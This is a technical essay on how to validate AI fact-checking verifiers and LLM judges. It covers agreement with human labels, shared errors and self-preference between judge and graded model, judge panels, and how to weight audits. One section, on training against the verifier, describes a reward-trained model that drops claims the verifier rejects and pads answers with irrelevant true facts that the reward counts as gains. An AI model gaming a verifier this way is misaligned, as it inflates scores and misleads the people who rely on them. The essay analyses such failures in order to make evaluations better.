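The case for search-using oracles began with *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SAFE. SAFE rewrites each claim to stand alone, checks that it is relevant to the question, searches Google and decides whether the results support it. Its labels agreed with crowdsourced human labels on 72% of 16,011 claims. A researcher checked a random 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the human labels.

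This is good evidence that SAFE beat those annotators. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its share of wins runs from about 67% to 83%, well above half. But the human labels came from FActScore, whose annotators could use only English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. In some disagreements, both labels may have been right given the evidence each side could use.

FActScore's annotators had also corrected the list of claims, so the comparison doesn't test SAFE's extractor. In the VeriFact study, Liu and colleagues found that this extractor missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer.

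The biggest gap is that nobody rechecked the 72% of claims on which SAFE and the annotators agreed. Both can be wrong about the same claim, for example when a mistake on Wikipedia also appears at the top of Google's results. If *e* is the share of agreed claims that both got wrong, their accuracies are

$$\text{SAFE}=0.72(1-e)+0.28\times 0.76,\qquad \text{annotators}\le 0.72(1-e)+0.28\times 0.24$$

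| Share of agreed claims that both got wrong | SAFE's accuracy | Annotators' accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.3% | 78.7% |
| 5% | 89.7% | 75.1% |
| 10% | 86.1% | 71.5% |
| 20% | 78.9% | 64.3% |

SAFE stays almost 15 points ahead of the annotators in every row, so the check shows that SAFE was better than they were, but not how accurate it was.

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, SAFE matched 84.5% of the human labels, each the majority vote of three people. If SAFE was equally accurate on the original 16,011 claims, *e* would be roughly 12%. The claims were different and majority votes can be wrong, but this estimate suggests that 93% is optimistic.

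Overall accuracy also doesn't show the direction of a verifier's errors. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators relabel claims that VeriScore had judged from search results, without showing them its labels. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. VeriScore labels a claim unsupported when its search finds nothing useful, so it can overstate a model's error rate even though most of its labels are right. SAFE may do the same, but the check of 100 disagreements can't show whether it does.

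### OpenAI's factuality graders

OpenAI defends its own grader in a similar way. For the GPT-5 system card, a model with web access looked for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. People independently judged the claims this grader extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to correctly find more errors than the people did.

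As with SAFE, this leaves out the claims both sides agreed on. People also judged only the claims that the grader extracted, so the check can't reveal errors in parts of the answer that the grader skipped. OpenAI doesn't report how many claims people judged, or how many of the disagreements the grader got right.

The 75% agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with the error rates. OpenAI's results chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as incorrect. When each claim is labeled either correct or incorrect, two sides can disagree only on claims that at least one of them marks incorrect. For people to dispute a quarter of the verdicts on gpt-5-thinking's claims, they would have had to mark at least 20% of those claims incorrect.

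The validation sample may have contained more errors than normal traffic, people may have wrongly flagged many correct claims, or the comparison may have used finer labels than right and wrong. Without knowing which, a reader can't use the 75% agreement to calculate a margin of error for the 4.5%.

OpenAI published its whole procedure for public prompts. o3 lists the factual claims in an answer, then another instance of o3 receives them in batches of ten, along with the original prompt and answer. It can make up to three web searches per claim, and marks each claim true, false or unsure, with links and excerpts. Under the prompt's instructions, o3 doesn't count an error if the evidence contradicts the extracted claim but not the original answer. This protects the tested model when bad extraction turns a true statement into a false claim, but it doesn't catch false statements that extraction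 turns into true claims. The card reports no human check of this second procedure, and o3 was also one of the models under test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra instead evaluate factuality on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error. Both measure how often the new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Checking for a known error is much easier than finding unknown ones, although the user who flagged it may have been wrong.

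Neither card's section on hallucinations describes the grader or reports how often it agrees with people. OpenAI's announcement of the updated GPT-5.6 Sol mentions a grading model with web access, so OpenAI still seems to use the same general method. The 75% figure dates from August 2025 and may not apply to the current grader.

The newer cards also leave out claim-level error rates, which can lead to a different conclusion than answer-level rates. On the same kind of flagged conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer.

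Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that testing on existing failures should give any new model a small edge. Even if a new model is no more accurate overall, it will make some of its mistakes elsewhere, so it will tend to do better on flagged conversations, which were chosen because an older model failed.

### Claude with search as an annotator

Obeso and colleagues trained hallucination detectors on more than 20,000 long answers labelled by an oracle. Five open models wrote the answers to fact-seeking prompts on topics including people, research and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet read each prompt and answer, picked out entities such as names, dates and citations, searched the web, and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated. They discarded any entity they couldn't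 match to the answer's text, because Claude occasionally annotated words that weren't there.

In the sentence about Holloway joining the survey in 1931, Claude would label just "1931", judging whether the date is right in that context. Claude is prompted to ignore small technicalities and look for things the model has clearly made up. This standard is more lenient than the definition of source support given earlier. The prompt also allows Claude to use its own knowledge as well as sources, so some labels may come from memory even though the pipeline has web search.

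To check the labels, a person looked up 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing Claude's verdicts, and reached the same verdict as Claude on 84% of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%.

In a larger check, a language model rewrote Wikipedia passages in a conversational style and inserted wrong dates, numbers and attributions. The researchers recorded the location of each error. Claude found 729 of the 904 errors in 100 texts (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it labelled.

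Claude correctly labelled all 729 planted errors that it selected for checking, but it missed the other 175 because it never selected the text containing them. A human audit of the entities it had labelled, like the sample of 50, could not have revealed this weakness in choosing what to check.

If 10 of 100 entities were wrong and both rates carried over, Claude would flag about 8 of the wrong ones and about 14 of the correct ones, so most of its flags would be mistaken. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline flags too much and that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than the errors models make on their own. Labels from the larger Claude Opus 4 gave the detectors similar scores, but two models from one company may make the same mistakes.

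### The argument from beating human annotators

The usual argument for treating an oracle's labels as truth is that human labelers make more mistakes. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in fields where each specialist had published, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Four fifths of those claims were unsupported by design, so the specialists must have failed to recognize at least 24% of the unsupported ones.

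However, this evidence also weakens the argument, because on material this difficult a verifier could label claims more accurately than the specialists and still get a third of them wrong.

The result also depends on which people the verifier is compared with. SAFE was compared mostly with single annotators limited to Wikipedia. When compared with the majority vote of three people with web access, SAFE disagreed on 15.5% of claims, and Zhao and colleagues count all of those disagreements as SAFE's errors. Individual mistakes partly cancel out in a vote, but a verifier that mislabels one type of claim is likely to do so every time.

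Accuracy also depends on the type of claim. On Huang and colleagues' benchmark of research claims, their own agent was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE. The benchmark's labels include corrections proposed by AI verifiers, which may exaggerate that lead, but a verifier that does well on biographies won't necessarily do well on research questions.

The specialists did much better when they could read a verifier's evidence. Whenever a verifier disagreed with the current label, it had to submit its reasons, and the specialist chose the stronger case. After four rounds with increasingly capable verifiers, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. This procedure also reopens only disputed claims, but the hidden claims measure accuracy on agreed claims too, which SAFE's and OpenAI's checks didn't. An evaluator can do the same by mixing claims with known answers into the set that the oracle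 labels, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

An oracle that outperforms a typical annotator is a good alternative to paying for one human label per claim, but evaluators still need to measure its errors. Even at the 93.3% ceiling in the table above, SAFE would mislabel nearly 7% of claims, which is more than the 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims that OpenAI's grader found incorrect.

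### Failures that come with searching

A verifier that uses web search can misjudge what it reads, as any verifier can, but faults in the web itself can also lead it to wrong labels. Few published studies measure how often this happens, so the importance of these faults is mostly a matter of judgement.

A verifier that uses web search can count copied errors as independent support. If one website wrongly gives 1931 as the year Holloway joined the survey and four others copy it, the verifier finds five sources that agree and accepts a false claim. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives fact-checking agents written rules based on the practice of human experts. These include criteria for whether sources are independent, a four-level ranking of source reliability and instructions to trace statistics to their origin. A verifier generally needs full pages to apply such rules, because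 a snippet rarely shows where a page got its information.

The web may also contain the answer being tested, either because someone posted the model's earlier reply to the same prompt or because a site consists of AI-written articles. For example, if a search engine indexed the million articles in LLMpedia, GPT-5-mini's errors would turn up as evidence for its own claims.

Fact-checking benchmarks have a related problem, because a search can find an article that already gives the verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study that found such leaks for most of the misinformation claims in one dataset. A cut-off date like OpenFC's helps if it falls before the tested answer was available, but it also excludes recent evidence and relies on pages having correct dates.

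Little-known people are especially easy to confuse with namesakes, because a search may return a more famous one. Zhao and colleagues note that Google's snippets often lack context, which makes the mix-up harder to notice. Giving the verifier the original prompt and answer, as OpenAI does, lets it check, for example, whether a page about a Maren Holloway is about the geologist in question.

Search results and pages also change over time. In *L-MARS* (2025), a study of a legal question-answering system, a person tried to repeat an AI judge's check of cited web pages. Of 20 pages the judge had reached, the person couldn't open 15. Of 15 pages the person could open, the judge had labelled 10 unreachable. Different network set-ups and slightly different tests may explain many of these mismatches, so the figures don't measure how fast the web changes.

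Saved links can't replace saved text. An evaluator using live search should also label all the models' answers in the same period. Otherwise, a change in the search results could look like a difference between the models.

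## Errors the verifier shares with the model it grades

OpenAI's published procedure had o3 check answers from several models, including o3. If o3 had learned a falsehood in training, it could repeat that falsehood in an answer and then accept it when grading. Web search reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A verifier's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is wrong about the same claims as the model being tested.

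### Equal accuracy, unequal treatment

Suppose models P and Q each write 100 claims, 20 of them false, and two verifiers label all 200. Each verifier accepts every true claim and 10 of the 40 false ones, so each has 95% accuracy and a 25% miss rate. Verifier A misses five false claims from each model. Verifier B, which learned many of the same falsehoods as P, misses nine from P and one from Q.

| | Error rate of P | Error rate of Q |
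|---|---|---|
| True | 20% | 20% |
| Measured by verifier A | 15% | 15% |
| Measured by verifier B | 11% | 19% |

Both verifiers undercount errors, but A scores the two models equally while B makes P look far better. The pooled accuracy, miss rate and false-alarm rate don't distinguish A from B, so an evaluator would have to measure the miss rate separately for each tested model.

A verifier can share errors with the model it grades for three reasons. Both may have learned the same falsehoods from similar training data, in which case the verifier accepts them whoever wrote the claim. The verifier may favour text from its own model family, so its verdict depends on the author. Or a developer may have used the verifier's labels as a training reward, which trains the tested model to write claims that this verifier accepts.

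### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions and how 71 models answered another set of 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

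Overlapping training data is the obvious explanation for the shared errors, though the study doesn't isolate its effect. Some questions also have a tempting wrong answer, which could lead different models to the same mistake, and a faulty answer key would make accurate models appear to share an error.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, which is much like checking claims from memory. The tested model gains credit when it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, and loses credit when it is right and the judge is wrong:

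$$\text{inflation}=P(\text{same wrong answer})-P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

Suppose the model is right on 70% of questions and the judge on 80%, and both are wrong on 15%. The judge is wrong on another 5% that the model gets right. If their answers match on 60% of the questions both get wrong, the model gains 9 points and loses 5, so its measured accuracy is 74%. If they match on only a third of those questions, the gain and loss cancel out and measured accuracy is the true 70%.

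In the experiment, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. An old verifier that labels claims from memory could therefore understate a new model's improvement.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias when nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without a reference. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers measured similarity by how much two models' answers overlap beyond the chance overlap expected from their accuracies. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with partial correlations between 0.35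 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Across 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

These judges had no evidence to read. Good evidence probably reduces the overlap in errors, since a verifier is less likely to accept 1931 when it has a passage that gives 1934. But models can misread the same passage in the same way, as the panel results below suggest.

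### Preference for a model's own text

FACTS Grounding is a Google benchmark in which models write long answers from a supplied document. Three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) decide whether the document supports each answer as a whole. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

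The individual scores are less consistent than that average suggests. On the 860 public prompts, Claude ranked its own answers first of nine models, while both other judges ranked them fourth. On the 859 private prompts, Claude ranked itself fourth too. In a counterexample from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), two other judges found the fewest hallucinations in Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second.

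In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) question how earlier studies measured self-preference. Those studies counted how often a judge chose its own answer over a better one. But the judge couldn't answer those questions well, so it may also be bad at comparing answers to them, and some of its choices may be guesses rather than self-preference.

To test this, the researchers repeated four earlier studies and added a control. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, authorship doesn't explain the original choice. The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

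The rest of the effect varies greatly between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 35.5%, almost the same as in the control. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own 62.0%, 19.3 points more than in the control. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier studies often attributed it to the wrong models. The control could hide some of the bias that matters here. If a replacement answer came from the judge's own model family, subtracting its score would remove any preference for that family along with the guesswork.

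None of these tests used single extracted claims. An extractor rewrites an answer as short, plain statements, which removes most of the author's style and should leave a verifier little to recognize. I therefore expect shared falsehoods to matter more than self-preference in claim-level evaluations. But an evaluator can check this by comparing the verifier's error rates on claims from its own model family and from other families.

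### Training against the verifier

Using a verifier's labels as a reward can raise its miss rate. Suppose a model writes 100 claims, 40 of them false, and the verifier accepts every true claim and 4 of the false ones, a miss rate of 10%. If training teaches the model to leave out every claim the verifier rejects, 64 claims remain, 4 of them false. The true error rate is now about 6%, but the measured error rate is zero and the verifier's miss rate on this model is 100%. A second verifier that misses the same claims would catch none of the four, while one with independent errors and the same original miss rate would catch most of them.

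In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used different models for training and evaluation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward based on *S*/(1 + *N*), the formula described earlier, plus a bonus when a judge preferred the new answer to the original model's.

| What is being judged | During training | In the final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual support | VeriScore's procedure run with Llama-3.3-70B | VeriScore's original fine-tuned models |
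| Helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |

Only the helpfulness judge was clearly stronger in the evaluation. Average factual precision on six sets of prompts rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time. Because the precision gain appeared with a verifier other than Llama-3.3-70B, it can't come entirely from exploiting Llama's quirks.

Using separate versions of VeriScore doesn't protect against faults in the procedure they share. Both versions search Google, ignore whether a claim is relevant, and use verifiers built on Llama models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training could still favour VeriScore's quirks, and they did not have people check the results.

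Their tests of other rewards show that a second verifier of the same type can miss irrelevant padding. Rewarding only precision and the number of supported claims gave the highest precision in the comparison, 74.5%, and raised the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 38.3. But GPT-4o preferred these answers only 36.9% of the time, because they included true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. The separate VeriScore models scored this kind of padding as an improvement, and only a judge with a different criterion caught the problem.

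### How much three verifiers gain

Several verifiers can label the same claims and take a majority vote. If each mislabels a share *e* of claims and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3$$

which is 2.8% when *e* is 10%. If all three always make the same mistakes, it stays at 10%.

The table below also includes a middle case with a correlation of 0.39 between any two verifiers' errors. This case assumes that the three verifiers succeed or fail together on 39% of claims and err independently on the rest. The last column shows the errors left if people correctly settle every claim the verifiers disagree on.

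| Correlation of errors | Majority vote wrong | Verifiers disagree | Wrong after people settle disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.39 | 5.6% | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

The middle value is the average correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine models from seven families. The models labelled pairs of texts for entailment, which is close to checking a claim against a passage. Kohli converts the average correlation *φ* among *k* judges into a number of independent votes:

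$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, three judges would be equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and a panel of any size with this correlation would be equivalent to at most 2.6.

The majority vote of nine judges matched the human label on 72.0% of 1,000 items. The best single judge matched it on 71.8%, and the predicted rate for a majority vote of independent judges was about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On the other two entailment datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

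Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more similar.

Panels can still be useful because an evaluator can't tell which single judge is best without human labels. Kohli notes that earlier work found panels better than the average judge, which is compatible with these results. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a majority vote of three judges sometimes beat the individual judges, although one judge outperformed the vote on a question-answering subset.

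Choosing verifiers from different companies helps less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may not help much. If two verifiers have miss rates *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub>, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share of false claims that both accept is

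$$M_1M_2+\rho\sqrt{M_1(1-M_1)\,M_2(1-M_2)}$$

If two verifiers have miss rates of 10% and 5%, they both miss the same error 0.5% of the time if their misses are independent, and at most 5% of the time if they are not. Using a second verifier from another company may lower the correlation between their misses, *ρ*, but if that verifier is also less accurate, the product of the two miss rates grows.

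Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They studied 15 open models using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing different families lowered the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. These results may not apply to written verdicts, but they suggest choosing a second verifier for its accuracy more than for its model family.

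### Averaging the judges in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding averages the scores of three judge models instead of taking a vote. Each judge's score is the share of answers it labels accurate. Jacovi and colleagues consider several judges essential because the benchmark also ranks the judge models. If one judge raises its own model's score by three points, the average rises by only one.

Averaging the judges' scores doesn't cancel errors that go in the same direction. On human-labelled answers, the three judges had miss rates of 32%, 45% and 56% with the prompts chosen for the benchmark, so the averaged score has a miss rate of 45%. This rate would be no lower if the judges' errors were independent, because no judge's verdict can overrule another's.

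*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the approach in the benchmark's second version, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. Another of its benchmarks, which compares short answers with a reference answer, uses only Gemini 2.5 Pro because a panel with o3 and Grok 4 produced the same rankings. That result is a reasonable basis for using one judge when the correct answer is supplied, but weaker support for using one on long answers.

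### Sending disagreements to people

Evaluators can also use a panel's disagreements to choose which claims people should read. In Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, three judges from different companies agreed on 87.7% of 11,943 claims, so people would need to settle the remaining 1,470 or so. Any false claim that all three judges accepted would stay in the results.

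Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that finds some of these shared errors without human labels. The evaluator gives two verifiers a claim and its opposite, for example that Holloway joined the survey before 1933 and that she joined in 1933 or later. Only one can be true, so if both verifiers accept both statements, they share an error. After the models' tendency to answer "yes" was removed, the check found between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair accepted, depending on the dataset.

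When both verifiers accept a false statement and reject the true one paired with it, their verdicts are as consistent as correct ones, so a consistency check can't find the error. People therefore need to review some unanimous verdicts as well as the disagreements.

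## Auditing candidates against human labels

Two verifiers can agree on a claim and both be wrong, so comparing candidates with each other never shows how often either of them errs. For that, people have to label some of the evaluation's own claims. A workable audit has four steps:

1. Draw claims from the answers under evaluation, cover every tested model, and take at most one claim from each answer, because claims from the same answer often share an error.
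2. Give two annotators the same written definition and the same evidence, along with the question and the sentences around the claim. Hide the verifier's verdict and the name of the tested model.
3. Let them label separately, then settle their disagreements by discussion or with a third person. Keep the original labels.
4. Report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

Covering every tested model matters because a verifier can judge one model's answers well and another's poorly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B mark answers from two smaller models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. On mathematics, the judge's Youden's J was 0.67 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.64 for Gemma 3's. On biology, it was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 for Gemma 3. An audit of Qwen's biology answers alone would have made the judge look usable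 for both models. A second judge, Mistral Large, showed nearly the same gap on biology, so the gap probably isn't due to Gemma 4 judging a model from its own family.

Verdicts are hidden from annotators because seeing them can sway the annotators' own labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, in which those who saw a language model's suggested labels worked no faster but moved their own labels towards the suggestions. When the researchers graded models against these labels, F1 for some labels rose by as much as 0.56. The tasks were subjective, and the effect is probably weaker when a passage plainly gives 1934 and the claim says 1931, but hiding the verdict has no downside.

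Amatya and colleagues' blind audit of VeriScore comes closest to these steps. Two of the researchers separately labelled the same 300 claims. They read up to ten search results per claim and, for biographies, up to ten Wikipedia passages, and judged each source on its own. They could not search further or use their own knowledge. They labelled a claim "cannot tell" if the evidence covered only part of it, was contradictory or concerned a namesake. These claims later counted as unsupported.

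### From verdict reliability to error rates

Most claims from a good model are supported, so a random sample contains few that the verifier rejected. Auditors often sample equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims instead. This sample gives a good estimate of how often each verdict is right. It doesn't directly give the miss rate (the share of unsupported claims the verifier accepts) or the false-alarm rate (the share of supported claims it rejects), because it over-represents rejected claims.

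The missing ingredient is the share of claims that the verifier accepts in the whole evaluation, which is the measured precision *P*. Write *v*<sub>S</sub> for the share of "supported" verdicts that are right and *v*<sub>U</sub> for the share of "unsupported" verdicts that are right. The true precision *π*, the miss rate *M* and the false-alarm rate *A* are then

$$\pi=P\,v_S+(1-P)(1-v_U),\qquad M=\frac{P(1-v_S)}{1-\pi},\qquad A=\frac{(1-P)(1-v_U)}{\pi}$$

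In Amatya and colleagues' audit, the two annotators gave the same label to 203 claims. VeriScore matched 84% of those labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. The left side of the table shows the approximate counts these percentages imply. The right side applies the 97% and 65% figures to 1,000 biography claims from the untrained model, whose measured precision was 35.1%.

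| | Sample: accepted | Sample: rejected | Per 1,000 claims: accepted | Per 1,000 claims: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly supported** | 118 | 28 | 340 | 227 |
| **Truly unsupported** | 4 | 53 | 11 | 422 |
| **Total** | 122 | 81 | 351 | 649 |

The true precision is about 57%, not 35%. The unweighted sample gives a miss rate of 7% (4 of 57) and a false-alarm rate of 19% (28 of 146). After weighting, these rates are 2.4% and 40%. The 84% agreement is also unweighted and would differ in the full set of claims.

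How reliable a verdict is also depends on the model being tested. Suppose VeriScore had these same two error rates on a model with a true precision of 90%. Per 1,000 claims, it would wrongly reject 360 and rightly reject about 98, so only 21% of its rejections would be right, down from 65%. An evaluator who applied the 65% figure to a much better model would badly underestimate that model's precision.

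### How firm is the 57%?

The 65% estimate is rough because it is based on only about 81 rejected claims. With sampling error alone, the true precision could be anywhere from 50% to 64%.

The audit also pooled 50 claims from each of six variants of the model. One variant, trained with FAITH, wrote less than one claim per biography on average but supplied a sixth of the sample. A third of the claims came from other kinds of prompt. Amatya and colleagues balanced the sample by relevance as well as by verdict, so half the claims were irrelevant, whereas only about 12% of the supported claims in the untrained model's biographies were. If VeriScore's accuracy differs for irrelevant claims, the percentages also need to be reweighted by relevance, which isn't possible with the published figures.

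The largest gap in the calculation is that it leaves out 58 of the 261 claims both annotators labelled, because they disagreed on them. If the 261 were still split about evenly between accepted and rejected, the annotators disagreed on some 50 rejected claims and fewer than 10 accepted ones. Depending on how a third person settled these disagreements, the true precision could be from about 46% to 73%. It is therefore fairly safe to say that VeriScore understates precision here, but the evidence doesn't support reporting 57% as the model's score.

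The 35.1% figure is an average over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Counting every claim equally gives a measured precision of 43% (12.0 supported claims out of 27.6 per answer), which the same correction raises to about 62%.

### A 3% "miss rate" that may really be 61%

The conversion matters just as much when auditors check mainly one verdict. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) examines all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini rejected as contradicting European guidelines. Of these, 284 were real errors, GPT-4.1-mini was wrong about 235, and the rest followed another source or another version of a guideline.

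An internist then checked 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts. The sample included all 11 that a second judge had disputed and 89 drawn at random from the other 289. Three of the 11 and two of the 89 were wrong. Because the sample overrepresented disputed claims, Masimov and colleagues weighted the two groups by their shares of all accepted claims, which lowered the estimated error rate from 5% to 3.2%.

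They call this 3.2% the miss rate, but it is the share of *accepted* claims that are wrong. Applied to all 14,274 accepted claims, it implies about 452 missed errors, compared with 284 caught. This report defines the miss rate as the share of all wrong claims that are accepted, which is 452 out of 736, or 61%. That estimate is based on only five wrong claims, so the miss rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 77%.

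Masimov and colleagues warn that trusting the verifier would roughly double the number of hallucinations detected. They are right about the detections, but the total error rate changes little. The verifier rejected 4.1% of the claims, and the corrected estimate is 4.9% because the verifier missed more errors than it raised false alarms. This comparison also mixes two criteria, since the researchers judged rejected claims against the guideline text and the internist judged accepted ones for clinical correctness.

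### Cancelling in a balanced sample

Saeed and Razniewski argue that their verifier's mistakes on LLMpedia's articles "largely cancel in aggregate". Their evidence is the audit described earlier, in which the annotator labelled 37 claims supported and the verifier 33. Because the two totals differ by only four claims, they consider the published 68.4% robust.

But the totals come from a sample in which a third of the verdicts were "refuted". In the real evaluation that share was 1.2%. The annotator confirmed 29 of the 33 "supported" verdicts and 31 of the 33 "insufficient" ones. For the supported total to reach 37, eight claims must have moved into that category, at least six of them from "refuted". Those six offset the four that moved out, and in the real mix they would barely count:

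| Verifier's verdict | Real share | Truly supported, from the audit | Contribution to precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 68.4% | 29 of 33 | 60.1 points |
| Insufficient | 30.5% | 2 of 33 | 1.8 points |
| Refuted | 1.2% | 6 of 33 | 0.2 points |

Weighted this way, the supported share is about 62%, which suggests that the verifier accepts too many claims. Without the weighting, the same labels seemed to show that it accepts slightly too few. The uncertainty is wide because there are only 33 "supported" verdicts, and the uncertainty in that row alone gives a range of roughly 52% to 67% for the supported share.

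The audit has other weaknesses. A single annotator saw each verdict and said whether it was right, which probably raised agreement. The figures also conflict. The reported agreement rate implies that the annotator confirmed 27 "refuted" verdicts, but the annotator's total for that label is 24. This discrepancy makes little difference to the supported share, but it matters to anyone using the refuted rate.

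*NumTrace* (2026) checks where AI agents got the numbers in their financial analyses. Its researchers had a financial analyst label a balanced sample of 60 passing and 60 failing claims for each of three agents, then correctly weighted the results to represent all claims. The pass rate was 88.0% by the analyst's labels and 90.6% by the automatic scorer. The analyst saw labels from two language models first, so the real gap may be larger.

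Labeling equal numbers of answers from each group is useful for learning about a rare verdict, but less useful for estimating the overall error rate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, estimates were typically off by 4.6 points when each group supplied the same number of answers, and by 2.5 points when the numbers were proportional to group size.

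### Human error limits what an audit can show

The two annotators in Amatya and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 78% of claims. VeriScore agreed with one on 80% and with the other on 75%, so it was about as close to each annotator as they were to each other. These figures alone can't show which of the three was most accurate.

If two annotators are each right with probability *p* and err independently, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree on 78% of claims, each is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would match either of them on only about 87% of claims. When both give the same label, that label is wrong about 2% of the time. This is a good reason to use two annotators, though real annotators tend to make mistakes on the same claims, so 2% is optimistic.

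Small human error rates distort the measured miss rate most when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and an annotator mislabels 2% of the supported claims and 2% of the unsupported ones. The annotator wrongly marks 19 supported claims as unsupported and correctly marks 49 unsupported claims. A perfect verifier accepts those 19 supported claims, so the audit would report a miss rate of 19 out of 68, or 28%. Before reporting a high miss rate for an accurate verifier, someone should recheck each apparent miss and some of the claims on which the verifier and annotator agree. SAFE's disagreement study did not recheck the agreed claims.

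Checking only one kind of label can introduce bias. In the cardiology study, the internist reviewed the 62 groups of matching claims that the researchers had marked as real errors, and overturned three. No comparable review covered the groups marked as verifier mistakes, so expert review could only lower the count of real errors. There is some reason to doubt the verifier-mistake labels too, because GPT-5.4, given the same passages, also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that people had labeled that way. GPT-5.4 had written the original answers, so there was no obvious reason to expect it to be biased against them.

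Discussion between annotators produces a single set of labels but doesn't show that the labels are right. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators labelled about 8,800 claims and actions from 20 research runs, with an initial kappa of 0.83, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed. Each pass took 25 to 50 hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per item. Seo and colleagues took about four minutes to re-read a disputed benchmark example, so some of the two annotators' judgements must have been quick.

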